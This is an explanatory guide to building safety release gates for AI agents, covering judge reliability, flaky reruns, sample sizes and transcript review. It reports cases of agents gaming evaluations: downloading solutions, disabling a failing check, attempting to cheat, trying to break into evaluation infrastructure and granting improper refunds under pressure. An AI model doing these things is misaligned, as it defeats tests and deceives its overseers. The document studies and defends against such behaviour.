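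This is strong evidence against trusting a judge outside the conditions in which someone has validated it, but it has an important limit for release gates. The researchers screened all outputs with another judge, StrongREJECT, and had people label only those it called harmful, to avoid spending the budget on obvious refusals. The data therefore provide little evidence about the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, and those misses are the errors that could produce a false pass.

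The screening also removed most of the easy cases, so the four judges would probably do better on a complete set of outputs. The study used chat models, so it cannot show how well judges assess agent transcripts. A team that asks people to check only the runs its judge has flagged will learn the judge's precision but, like the study, not how many runs the judge wrongly left unflagged.

### How the wording changes the verdict

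In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) changed only the judge's instructions, keeping the judge and the outputs the same. Six models answered 400 harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers with 12 different prompts, making 28,812 judgments. Each prompt asked the judge either to assess each claim separately or to give an overall verdict, and half of the prompts also gave it the role of an expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

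The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure or role produced differences of up to 20.1 points. For GPT-4.1, the full range was only 2.1 points.

A small difference can change a release decision. The judge labeled between 0.0% and 4.2% of MiniMax M2's answers harmful, depending on the prompt. Under a 2% limit, like the mail agent's, the model would pass with seven of the prompts and fail with five. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell which prompts were more accurate.

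The largest differences occurred where the standard was unclear. The harmful rate varied by 39.6 points for requests involving copyright, but by no more than 5.4 for any other subject. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests and probably explains most of the overall variation. A judge looking for "customer data sent to an address not on the account" should therefore be less sensitive to wording than one looking for "inappropriate disclosure".

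Zhang's outputs came from chat models. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested four small commercial judges on agent transcripts. They rewrote the safety policy in the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, and three annotators had to agree that each pair of policies was equivalent. They also ran identical prompts repeatedly to measure how often verdicts changed without a rewrite, and subtracted that rate from their results. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to the beginning had the largest effect, changing up to 9.1% of verdicts after the subtraction. In one run, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. The judge repeatedly called the run unsafe under the original policy, but safe after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front.

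Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts concerned clear cases and policies with the same meaning, so ambiguity in the cases cannot explain them. But Weng and colleagues took 300 transcripts from one of their two datasets, and half of these were deliberately ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the whole dataset. An ordinary sample would probably produce fewer changed verdicts overall.

Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one had a much larger effect. When phrases such as "any violation" became "clear and significant violations", between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues say the judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones, but by these figures the reaction to real changes is much stronger. Because the judges do follow the policy, someone who wants an agent to pass can get many more safe verdicts by softening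 a few phrases.

A stronger judge solves part of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts after an equivalent rewrite than when given the same prompt again. However, it changed 6.3% of its verdicts on identical prompts, and 31% of all its changes were still on clear cases with equivalent policies. Switching to the lenient policy moved 118 of 200 verdicts from unsafe to safe.

### Agreement between judges

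Agreement among several judges is not a reliable substitute for human labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a verdict that people considered wrong. When all the other judges were wrong, the remaining one was also wrong much more often than usual. Judges with similar training probably have similar weaknesses, so adding a rule-based check is likely to catch more than adding another judge.

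Percent agreement is also misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two judges each flag 5% of the mail agent's runs at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) without detecting anything. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a test that gave judges the same responses in six languages. On advice and automated decisions in areas such as finance, the judge Command A reached the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time. But its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.09, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance.

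The study compared six judges on six criteria, including whether a response was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it contained warnings. The judges were more consistent on violence and other obvious harms than on financial advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the financial and similar advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges mostly disagreed. Somebody at the company has to decide which standard applies, so averaging the verdicts would not settle the disagreement.

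### Validating the judge

For the mail agent, the team could validate its judge in six steps:

1. For each hazard, the team writes down what counts as a leak and gives the same definition to the judge and the human reviewers.
2. It draws a random sample of both flagged and unflagged runs for each hazard. The flagged runs show the judge's precision, but only the unflagged ones can reveal what it missed.
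3. Two reviewers label each run without seeing the judge's verdict, the other reviewer's label or the version of the agent. They resolve any disagreements before comparing their labels with the judge's.
4. The team calculates sensitivity and specificity separately for each hazard. If it sampled a quarter of the unflagged runs, each missed leak in the sample stands for about four in the whole set.
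5. It repeats the check whenever the judge, its instructions or the agent changes, and includes some of the previously labelled runs to see whether the judge's verdicts on them have changed.
6. It reports the sensitivity with a confidence interval next to the agent's unsafe rate.

The second step can require reading more than half of the unflagged runs. Suppose all 200 runs reach the planted message and the judge flags 6 of the 10 unsafe ones and no safe ones. Four leaks remain among the 194 unflagged runs. Reviewers who read 50 of these at random have a 30% chance of finding no leaks, and may then conclude that the judge is perfect. They would need to read 102 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With a suite this small, it makes sense to read all 200 runs at least once and rely on the judge for later evaluations.

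Unsafe runs may still be too scarce to measure sensitivity well. Engineers can add canary transcripts, made by inserting leaks into safe transcripts, and compare how often the judge flags the canaries and the originals, as Mohammadi did with faults. Inserted leaks may be easier to spot than real ones, so the team should report results for the two separately.

The gate should also allow for uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity. If the judge flags 30 of 50 unsafe runs, its estimated sensitivity is 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.46 to 0.72. When all 200 runs reach the message, the limit of 4 unsafe runs allows two flags at a sensitivity of 0.6, but only one at 0.46. A cautious team would set the gate at one flag until it has labelled more runs.

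## Repeating runs and handling flaky failures

The judge may flag a leak in one run of the mail agent, then pass the agent when the harness runs the same case again. This is a *flaky result*, a verdict that changes between runs although the agent and the test case are unchanged. Software engineers often rerun a test after a flaky failure and ignore the failure if the test passes. Doing this with an agent's unsafe acts can produce false passes, because the agent itself may behave differently from run to run.

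### Where the variation comes from

| Source | How it might look with the mail agent | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Model sampling | The agent obeys the planted instruction in some runs and ignores it in others | Repeat the case in an identical environment |
| Numerical variation | A rounding difference changes one word and then the agent's next action | Repeat the case with random sampling switched off |
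| Infrastructure | The mock mail server times out before the agent can send anything | Check the logs for crashes, time-outs and overloaded machines |
| Changing tools | A search tool returns different results on different days | Replay a stored sequence of tool calls and compare the responses |
| Judge noise | The judge gives two different verdicts on one transcript | Send the judge the same transcript several times |

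A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory it should produce the same output every time. In practice, the hardware may group its calculations differently from one run to the next, and the rounding differences can change which token is most probable.

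*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between repeated runs. It tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst of a combination's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% with the same scaffold.

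Small differences between runs grow because each token affects the ones after it. In two runs of one task at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens and then worded its next reasoning step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to 0, which switches off random sampling, can also change how well an agent works. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at temperature 0. A release evaluation should therefore use the production temperature. Temperature 0 did not make these agents' scores steadier either, since the standard deviation between runs was at least as large as at the usual temperature in every comparison.

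Noise in a judge's labels can look like variation in the agent. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that determine the random draws). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers.

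Some of the label changes came from the vague middle category, partial compliance. When Larsen used only two labels, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 25% to 18% if partial compliance counted as harmful, and to 11% if it counted as safe. Copyright requests had the least stable labels, as in Zhang's comparison of judge prompts.

The judge also caused some of the label changes. Larsen looked at requests that a model had answered identically five times at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 had 154 such requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to the identical answers for 9 of them. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature 0, and probably more, because most requests never produced five identical answers. For Llama 3.1, the judge gave mixed labels for only 1 of 643 such requests, so a team can't assume that judge noise measured on one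 agent will be the same for another. The judge ran at temperature 1.0, which probably made its labels less consistent.

When agents carry out long tasks, the agent's own behavior may cause more of the variation in results than the judge does. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the nightly tests of a commercial coding agent. The researchers ran one configuration five times on 32 cases. It passed the coded checks every time in 15 cases, failed every time in one, and gave mixed results in the other 16. Yet the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a steady average can hide flaky results in half the cases. The coded checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in that score, so most of the variation came from whether the agent finished the task, not from the judge's ratings.

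Podivilov and colleagues also found faults in the infrastructure. The model Kimi K2.6 came last in their ranking, largely because a service between the model and the agent mishandled the arguments of the model's tool calls. In another case, the agent crashed because of a race condition, a fault that depends on which of several simultaneous operations finishes first. Before excusing such a failure, the team should check whether customers will use the faulty component. A fault in a hosting service used only in testing won't affect them, but a race condition in the scaffold could.

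Engineers can keep some of the tools an agent uses from changing between runs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, fixed each business application's version, settings and data, and restored it to the same starting state before every run. A model run by a hosting service is harder to control. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed their agents' versions and the model names, but the hosting services chose which build of each model to run and could change it at any time.

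### Flaky tests in the Chromium browser

Chromium, the open-source project that Google's Chrome browser is based on, has about 200,000 automated tests. When a test fails on a new version of the code, the system reruns it up to five times. If every rerun fails, the system blocks the version. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and the failure does not block the version.

In *Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2021) examined 2,000 Chromium builds, each of which tests one state of the code. By Chromium's own labels, 81% of the failures were false alerts. Developers who investigated all of them would waste much of their time and might stop taking any failure seriously. A pass on a rerun shows that a failed test is flaky, but a test that fails every rerun may still be flaky. Haben and colleagues cite earlier work in which some flaky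 tests took up to 10,000 reruns to expose.

*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023), a later study by the same group, examined what developers would lose by distrusting flaky tests. It covered 10,000 builds over nine months, each with at least one flaky test. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a new fault in some build, 897 (38%) were flaky in another. In 1,766 (73%) of the 2,415 builds where tests revealed a new fault, every test that did so had been flaky in an earlier build. A team that had deleted its flaky tests would therefore have had no test left to reveal the faults in those builds.

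Haben and colleagues also tried software that predicts from the words in a test's code whether the test is flaky, so that developers could dismiss failures without rerunning anything. When the software labeled a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time. But it also labeled as flaky 1,768 of the 2,320 failures caused by real faults (76.2%). Flaky failures outnumbered real ones by about 94 to 1, so labeling every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time. A version trained on individual failures instead of tests mislabeled only 20.3% of the real ones, but it left developers with more flaky failures to investigate.

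The 76.2% applies to the predictor, not to Chromium's rerun rule. The study can't show how many faults the rerun rule misses, because it treats that rule's labels as correct. If a real fault makes a test fail only sometimes, Chromium usually labels the failure flaky and the study counts it as a false alert. In one of the study's examples, which may be such a fault, a test that prints an oversized page timed out once and passed when rerun. Developers reported that the test used so much memory that the browser's graphics process sometimes crashed, which could presumably also happen to someone printing a similar page.

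### Why an unsafe act counts even if it does not recur

A conventional program should usually do the same thing each time it receives the same input, so if its test results vary, engineers have some reason to suspect the test or the machine. An agent's actions, however, depend partly on chance, both in testing and after release. If the mail agent leaks data in one run and handles the same message properly in the next, both runs are valid observations of its behaviour, and the safe run doesn't cancel the leak.

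If the released agent leaks data half the time in a certain situation, about half of the customers in that situation will have their data exposed, and a rerun can't undo that. An attacker can also keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and harmful request in which the model fully complied at least once. For the median combination, an attacker would expect to succeed after two attempts.

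A rule that reruns only failures also corrects errors in only one direction. It can change an unsafe verdict to safe, but it never checks whether a safe verdict would have turned out unsafe on another run. The next table compares three rules for blocking an agent because of one test case, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes and the runs are independent:

| Chance that a run is unsafe | Block if all six runs are unsafe | Block if at least three of five are unsafe | Block if any of five is unsafe |
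|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 1% | almost never | 0.001% | 4.9% |

Chromium's rule would block an agent only after six unsafe runs, the original failure and five failed reruns. If the agent is unsafe in half its runs of a case, the rule would block it with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. A rule that blocks after any unsafe run in five would block it with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Even an agent that is unsafe nine times out of ten would get past Chromium's rule almost half the time.

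Taking the majority of several verdicts hides rare failures. Larsen used the majority label as the standard for deciding how many samples an evaluation needs. At temperature 1.0, a single label for Llama 3.1 agreed with the majority of five 90.3% of the time. This shows how well one run predicts a model's usual answer, but a gate also has to detect unusual answers. A case that is unsafe in 40% of runs will often have a safe majority.

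### Measuring success over several attempts

Two measures make the difference between these rules explicit. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. Suppose the harness runs a case *m* times and *c* of the runs succeed. Then the estimates for that case are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

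where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The result for a whole suite is the average over its cases. If 7 of 10 runs of a case succeed, for example, any five of them must include at least two successes, so pass@5 is 100%. Only 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain nothing but successes, so pass^5 is about 8%.

The gap between these measures can be wide. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview on one scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs (pass@5), and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). A developer who can check the results and keep a correct one benefits from the higher rate, while a user who needs the agent to work every time gets something closer to the lower one.

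Chromium's rule amounts to pass@6 in a safety-behaviour test, because one safe run in six is enough to pass. The gate should instead use pass^k, which requires all k runs to be safe. The mail agent is safe in 95% of all runs on its suite. Its pass@5 of 99.7% makes it look almost perfect, but its pass^5 is 90.3%, because it is rarely safe five times in a row on the 20 risky cases.

In a dangerous-capability test, where success means the agent completed a harmful task, pass@k is the cautious choice because an attacker can retry and may need only one success. A single attempt can understate what an agent can do. In Shi and colleagues' tests on office work, taking the best of three attempts raised the average score of four models by about 8 points.

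Keeping the best attempt can also favour unsafe conduct. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each under fixed conditions, for a total of 312 runs. Only 10 runs broke the rules on how the agents could use the data, but these included the seven highest-scoring runs. A team that selected by score alone would probably have chosen a rule-breaking run. The researchers recommend rejecting such runs before comparing scores.

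### Investigating flags instead of rerunning them

A gate that blocks an agent after any flag can block safe agents when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the harness runs each of the 200 mail cases five times and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe runs. A perfectly safe agent would collect about 10 flags in 1,000 runs, so the gate would almost always block it. More cases or repeats would make a wrongful block even more likely.

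Requiring a second flag on a rerun would reduce those 10 false flags to an average of 0.1, provided the judge's mistakes are independent. But it would also discard genuine leaks, and a larger share of them when the agent leaks less often. It would discard half of the leaks in a case where the agent leaks half the time, and 90% in a case where it leaks one time in ten.

Investigating the original run is safer. Reading 10 flagged runs takes little time compared with preparing 200 cases, and the evidence already exists. If the mail server's delivery log shows that customer data went to the planted address, the leak counts, no matter how many later runs are clean. If the log and transcript show that the judge was wrong, the team removes the flag and records why. If a crash or time-out spoiled the run, it is invalid. Until the team replaces it, they check the gate twice, once counting the run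 as a pass and once as a failure.

A judge asked to review a run again can repeat its mistake or change a correct verdict by chance. Even the strongest judge that Weng and colleagues tested sometimes changed its verdict on an identical prompt. A second verdict may help a reviewer decide which runs to read first, but it should not cancel a flag unless a person has checked the records.

The team can still rerun a flagged case to find out how often the unsafe act occurs, which helps the engineers who have to fix it. The team should choose the number of reruns in advance and report all the results, including the original one. Because the team chose the case for having failed, its rate doesn't describe the whole suite. To estimate the overall rate fairly, the harness has to repeat the unflagged cases as often as the flagged ones. Rerunning only the failures until they pass is a smaller version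 of resubmitting an agent until it passes the gate.

### How many clean runs are enough

A few clean runs say little about rare failures. If an agent acts unsafely with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate is below 1%, a team needs enough runs that an agent with a rate of exactly 1% would stay clean no more than 5% of the time:

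0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The team therefore needs 299 clean runs. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. If one run turns out unsafe, the team needs considerably more evidence to reach the same conclusion:

| Unsafe rate to rule out | Runs needed with none unsafe | Runs needed with one unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
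| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The team has to choose the number of runs before it sees the results. If it adds runs whenever a failure occurs and stops as soon as the numbers look good, the confidence level no longer holds.

A small sample can easily miss a rare failure. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay experiment, two of the six pairings broke no rules in 52 runs each. By the same calculation, either could still break the rules up to 5.6% of the time. The pairing with the most violations broke the rules in 5 of its 52 runs, and a team that looked at only three of those 52 runs would have had a 73% chance of seeing no violations.

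These counts apply only to runs that reach the hazard and that the judge scores correctly. If the judge flags 60% of unsafe runs, an agent that is unsafe in 1% of runs is flagged in only 0.6% of them, so the team would need 498 runs without a flag. If only 60% of runs reach the planted message, the team has to start about 830 runs to get 498 that do.

The counts also assume that the runs represent the work the agent will do, so 299 repeats of one message are not enough. Suppose one in 20 kinds of planted message always fools the mail agent and the rest never do. If the team picks one message at random and runs it 299 times, it has a 95% chance of recording 299 clean runs. If it picks 60 messages at random and runs each five times, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 5%. With 299 different messages, the chance is close to zero.

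A formula for the uncertainty shows what repeats can contribute. If a team draws *n* cases at random and runs each *k* times, then

variance of the measured unsafe rate = B / n + W / (n × k),

where B is the variance of the true unsafe rates between cases and W is the average variance between runs of the same case. Repeats reduce only the second term. For messages like those in the mail agent's suite, with a 10% share of risky cases that are unsafe half the time, B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 cases run once. Running the same cases five times reduces it to 1.2 points, whereas using the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different cases reduces it to 0.7.

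New cases are therefore a better use of a fixed number of runs if the aim is to estimate how the agent will behave on all its mail. But writing new cases takes more work than repeating old ones, and repeats show which cases fail only some of the time. They also make it less likely that a gate will pass an agent by luck on a given suite. If the harness runs the mail agent's 200 cases five times and has no faults, the 2% limit allows 20 unsafe runs in 1,000. The agent would be expected to have 50, and its chance of passing drops from 0.6% to less than one in a billion.

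Repeats also help in comparing two versions of an agent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point difference on their benchmark takes about 9 complete runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures assume a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a convenient approximation for the same purpose:

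runs of each version = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)².

The mail agent's unsafe rate on its suite has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points between runs. Detecting a one-point difference between two similar versions would take about 20 full runs of the suite per version. With only one run of each, the new version could easily look safer when it is less safe.

### The mail agent with three faults

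In the mail agent's harness, only 60% of runs reach the planted message, and the judge catches only 60% of the leaks. Suppose the team adds a rerun rule that counts a flag only if the judge also flags a single repeat of the case.

Each of the 20 risky cases has a 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 chance of being flagged in one run, and a 0.18² = 0.0324 chance of being flagged twice in a row. The harness therefore counts an average of only 20 × 0.0324 = 0.65 failures, although the agent would leak data in an average of 10 of the 200 cases if every run reached the message.

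| Harness | Expected counted failures | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 10 | 0.6% |
| Rerun rule only | 5 | 41% |
| Reach rate of 60% and sensitivity of 0.6 | 3.6 | 72% |
| Rerun rule and reach rate of 60% | 1.8 | 97% |
| All three faults | 0.65 | over 99.9% |

The rerun rule is so damaging in combination with the other faults because they can hide a leak on the rerun even if the first run exposed it. The rerun may crash before the agent opens the message, or the judge may miss the leak. The calculation treats the two runs as independent. If a judge always catches some kinds of leak and always misses others, the rule does less additional harm than calculated.

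Dropping the rerun rule brings the chance of passing back to 72%. Running every case five times doesn't lower that chance. With the other two faults still in place, the harness would record 18 flags in 1,000 runs on average, or 1.8%, which is under the 2% limit. The agent passes about 75% of the time, and more repeats would bring that closer to 100%, because the harness would measure the wrong rate more precisely.

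Repeating runs helps once the team adjusts the gate for the other faults. About 600 of the 1,000 runs reach the planted message, so a 2% limit allows 12 unsafe runs. A judge that catches 60% of leaks would flag about 7 of those 12, so the gate should accept no more than 7 flags. The agent then passes about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 10% with the same adjustment but only one run per case.

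## Reading transcripts for invalid passes

Repeated runs can't expose a fault that affects every run in the same way. If the mail agent's search tool fails on long threads, the agent will miss the planted message in all five runs, and the harness will record five safe runs. Each is an *invalid pass*, a run whose result favours release but gives no evidence about what the test case is meant to measure. An invalid pass gets the same score as a valid one, so a person or a model has to read the transcript to tell them apart.

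*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should routinely read transcripts as part of testing, because a pass or fail result leaves out the actions that led to it. The paper recommends recording everything the agent received and did, and how the scorer reached its decision. Without the agent's full instructions, for example, a reviewer can't tell whether a shortcut broke the rules.

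### What a score leaves out

An agent can pass a task by taking a shortcut. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. CAISI found that GPT-5 had downloaded a walkthrough of one puzzle, searched it for text in the flag format and submitted the match. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made one of the program's own checks fail. It disabled the check instead, and the scorer accepted the solution. Agents in the same logs also tried shortcuts that never worked, such as guessing flags, and these attempts can't be seen in the scores.

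A low score can be just as misleading. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by nine models from 2024 and 2025. About 30% of one model's attempts ran to some 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those attempts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The pass rate showed only that the model had not solved these tasks, and AISI could not tell whether it was able to. A gate for dangerous capabilities would have treated the refusals as evidence that it was not. Missing tools can also lower a score. Kirgis and colleagues report that the research organisation Transluce raised performance on one hacking evaluation by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

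A correct result can also follow a harmful act. The mail agent might look through three other customers' accounts before it finds the right one, and then send a correct reply. A scorer that searches outgoing mail for leaks will pass this run, even if the company forbids its agents from browsing accounts. Kirgis and colleagues cite web agents that violated written policies about when they needed the user's input.

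Sometimes the answer comes from the scaffold, not the model. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes several such cases on its public ranking. One agent, ForgeCode, begins by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The developers of another agent, Pilot, had uploaded each task's test files as part of its setup, which they called an accident. A third agent, OB-1, contained encrypted solutions. The organisers scored ForgeCode's affected runs as zero and removed the other two agents from the ranking. A company could easily repeat Pilot's mistake, for example by leaving the labels in a settings folder that the mail agent's scaffold loads at the start.

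### Where to look first

Invalid passes are among the results that favour release, but engineers tend to read the transcripts of failures because they want to fix them. The results that favour release are the safe runs in the mail agent's suite and the unsolved tasks in a dangerous-capability test, which is why AISI began by reading failed attempts. Terminal-Bench, which ranks agents by skill, now requires a transcript of every passing run and has a judge read each one.

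When there are too many transcripts to read, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, runs that came close to a limit, and cases where the model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Simple counts can also help. AISI established how often its model refused by plotting the length of all the transcripts. The plot showed a cluster at around 800 messages.

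Reading transcripts can also reveal whether the agent saw signs that it was being tested. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. A safe run after such a message may be weak evidence of how the agent behaves with real users.

### CAISI's review procedure

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system of reviewer models, which are judges that look for cheating and other invalid results. Together with the practices that CAISI recommends to other evaluators, it amounts to a procedure in seven steps:

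1. Start with over-sensitive reviewers. CAISI asked early versions to flag any internet search, or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People can discard false alarms later, but they may never read a transcript that no reviewer has flagged.
2. Supply the score and the intended solution. The reviewers had trouble working out whether an agent had succeeded, and they often mistook legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for cheating. They became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the benchmark's own write-ups and solution files.
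3. Give examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI wrote a separate list for each benchmark and added an "other" category for kinds of cheating that nobody had foreseen.
4. Combine several reviewers. Three models read each transcript, and each gives its findings a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Where the reviewers disagree, an unclear rule is often the reason.
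5. Confirm the findings by hand. CAISI's staff checked every case of successful cheating that it reported, using the message numbers to find the relevant passage.
6. Keep the labels from this check, and use them to test later versions of the system. Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole setup again whenever the reviewer model changes, because another model may interpret the same instructions differently.
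7. Use the findings to repair the tasks and clarify the rules. After models had crashed servers with generic attacks, CAISI told them that such an attempt would count as a failure. Clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

If agents rarely break a rule, CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs afterwards. If they break it often, the harness can include a judge that automatically marks such runs as failures. Transcripts can also show that two evaluators tested under different conditions. CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it.

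CAISI's published figures include only findings with an average confidence of at least 5. If reviewers who find nothing count as zero, a finding that only one of three reviewers reports is excluded even at the maximum confidence of 10, because the average is 3.3. The threshold reduces false alarms in a published statistic, but for a safety gate, a release team would do better to read every run that any reviewer has flagged.

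### Faulty tasks in a customer-service test

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline, which resembles the mail agent's work. An agent answers a simulated airline customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. The researchers had results from 13 models on 50 tasks. They first looked at tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where the more capable agents did worse, and used them to write instructions for two reviewer models. They then checked every task by hand.

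Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. In the other nine, the reference answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by including a cancellation that the policy did not allow. When the researchers excluded all 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Agents must therefore have scored about 1.6% on the faulty tasks (2 × 20.8 − 40.0).

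The nine policy conflicts are the most serious for a release gate, because an agent fails the task by following the policy and may pass by breaking it. If the mail agent's engineers had labelled a case this way, a version of the agent that followed the policy more closely would look worse.

The transcripts also showed a difference in behaviour that was not visible in the scores. In 13 of the valid tasks, the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, but any team can count such concessions separately from the pass scores.

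The two reviewer models found nearly all the faulty tasks, along with many that the researchers considered sound. The last two rows of this table follow from the published results for each task:

| Which tasks count as flagged | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks found | Sound tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by GPT-5 | 35 | 23 of 25 | 12 |
| Flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 of 25 | 9 |
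| Flagged by both | 29 | 22 of 25 | 7 |
| Flagged by either | 39 | 25 of 25 | 14 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree would give people ten fewer tasks to read but miss three faulty ones. The figures probably overstate the reviewers' accuracy, because the researchers had seen the automated findings before labeling the tasks themselves. People also disagree on some tasks. A team at Amazon that examined the same tasks agreed with the researchers on 41 of 50.

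Repairing a benchmark can change a release decision even if it hardly changes how agents rank. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and published a corrected version. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, while the order stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.958). But a release gate compares each agent's score with a fixed limit, and 12 points could easily move an agent across it. After a repair, the team therefore has to reconsider the limit as well as rerun the agent.

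### AISI's search for cheating

In July 2026, AISI published the cheating study whose definition and overall range appear in the first section. The agents had to find flags in simulated networks and programs while staying within each task's rules, and nobody prompted them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for each model from AISI's charts, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the number of runs as 475 per model. The intervals here assume that the runs were independent:

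| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3% to 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9% to 15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8% to 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8% to 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.6% |

Chance could account for the differences between neighbouring models, though probably not for the gap between the first and the last. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a lot, so a team can't assume that a new version will cheat as often as the last one.

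These rates are lower bounds. AISI used a language model to monitor the transcripts for cheating and revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which can also make a monitor miss more cheating. AISI tested it on examples of cheating that people had found to estimate how much it missed, but published no figure. That test could not measure how well the monitor catches kinds of cheating that people also overlook. For its published capability results, AISI also reviews transcripts by hand, and it knows of no case where undetected cheating inflated a score.

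In the unsolvable task from the first section, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, but a score would have shown only that it failed the task. AISI says the attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but could have succeeded against less secure systems. A reviewer should disregard the failure when measuring the model's skill, but keep the attempted break-in as evidence of its behaviour.

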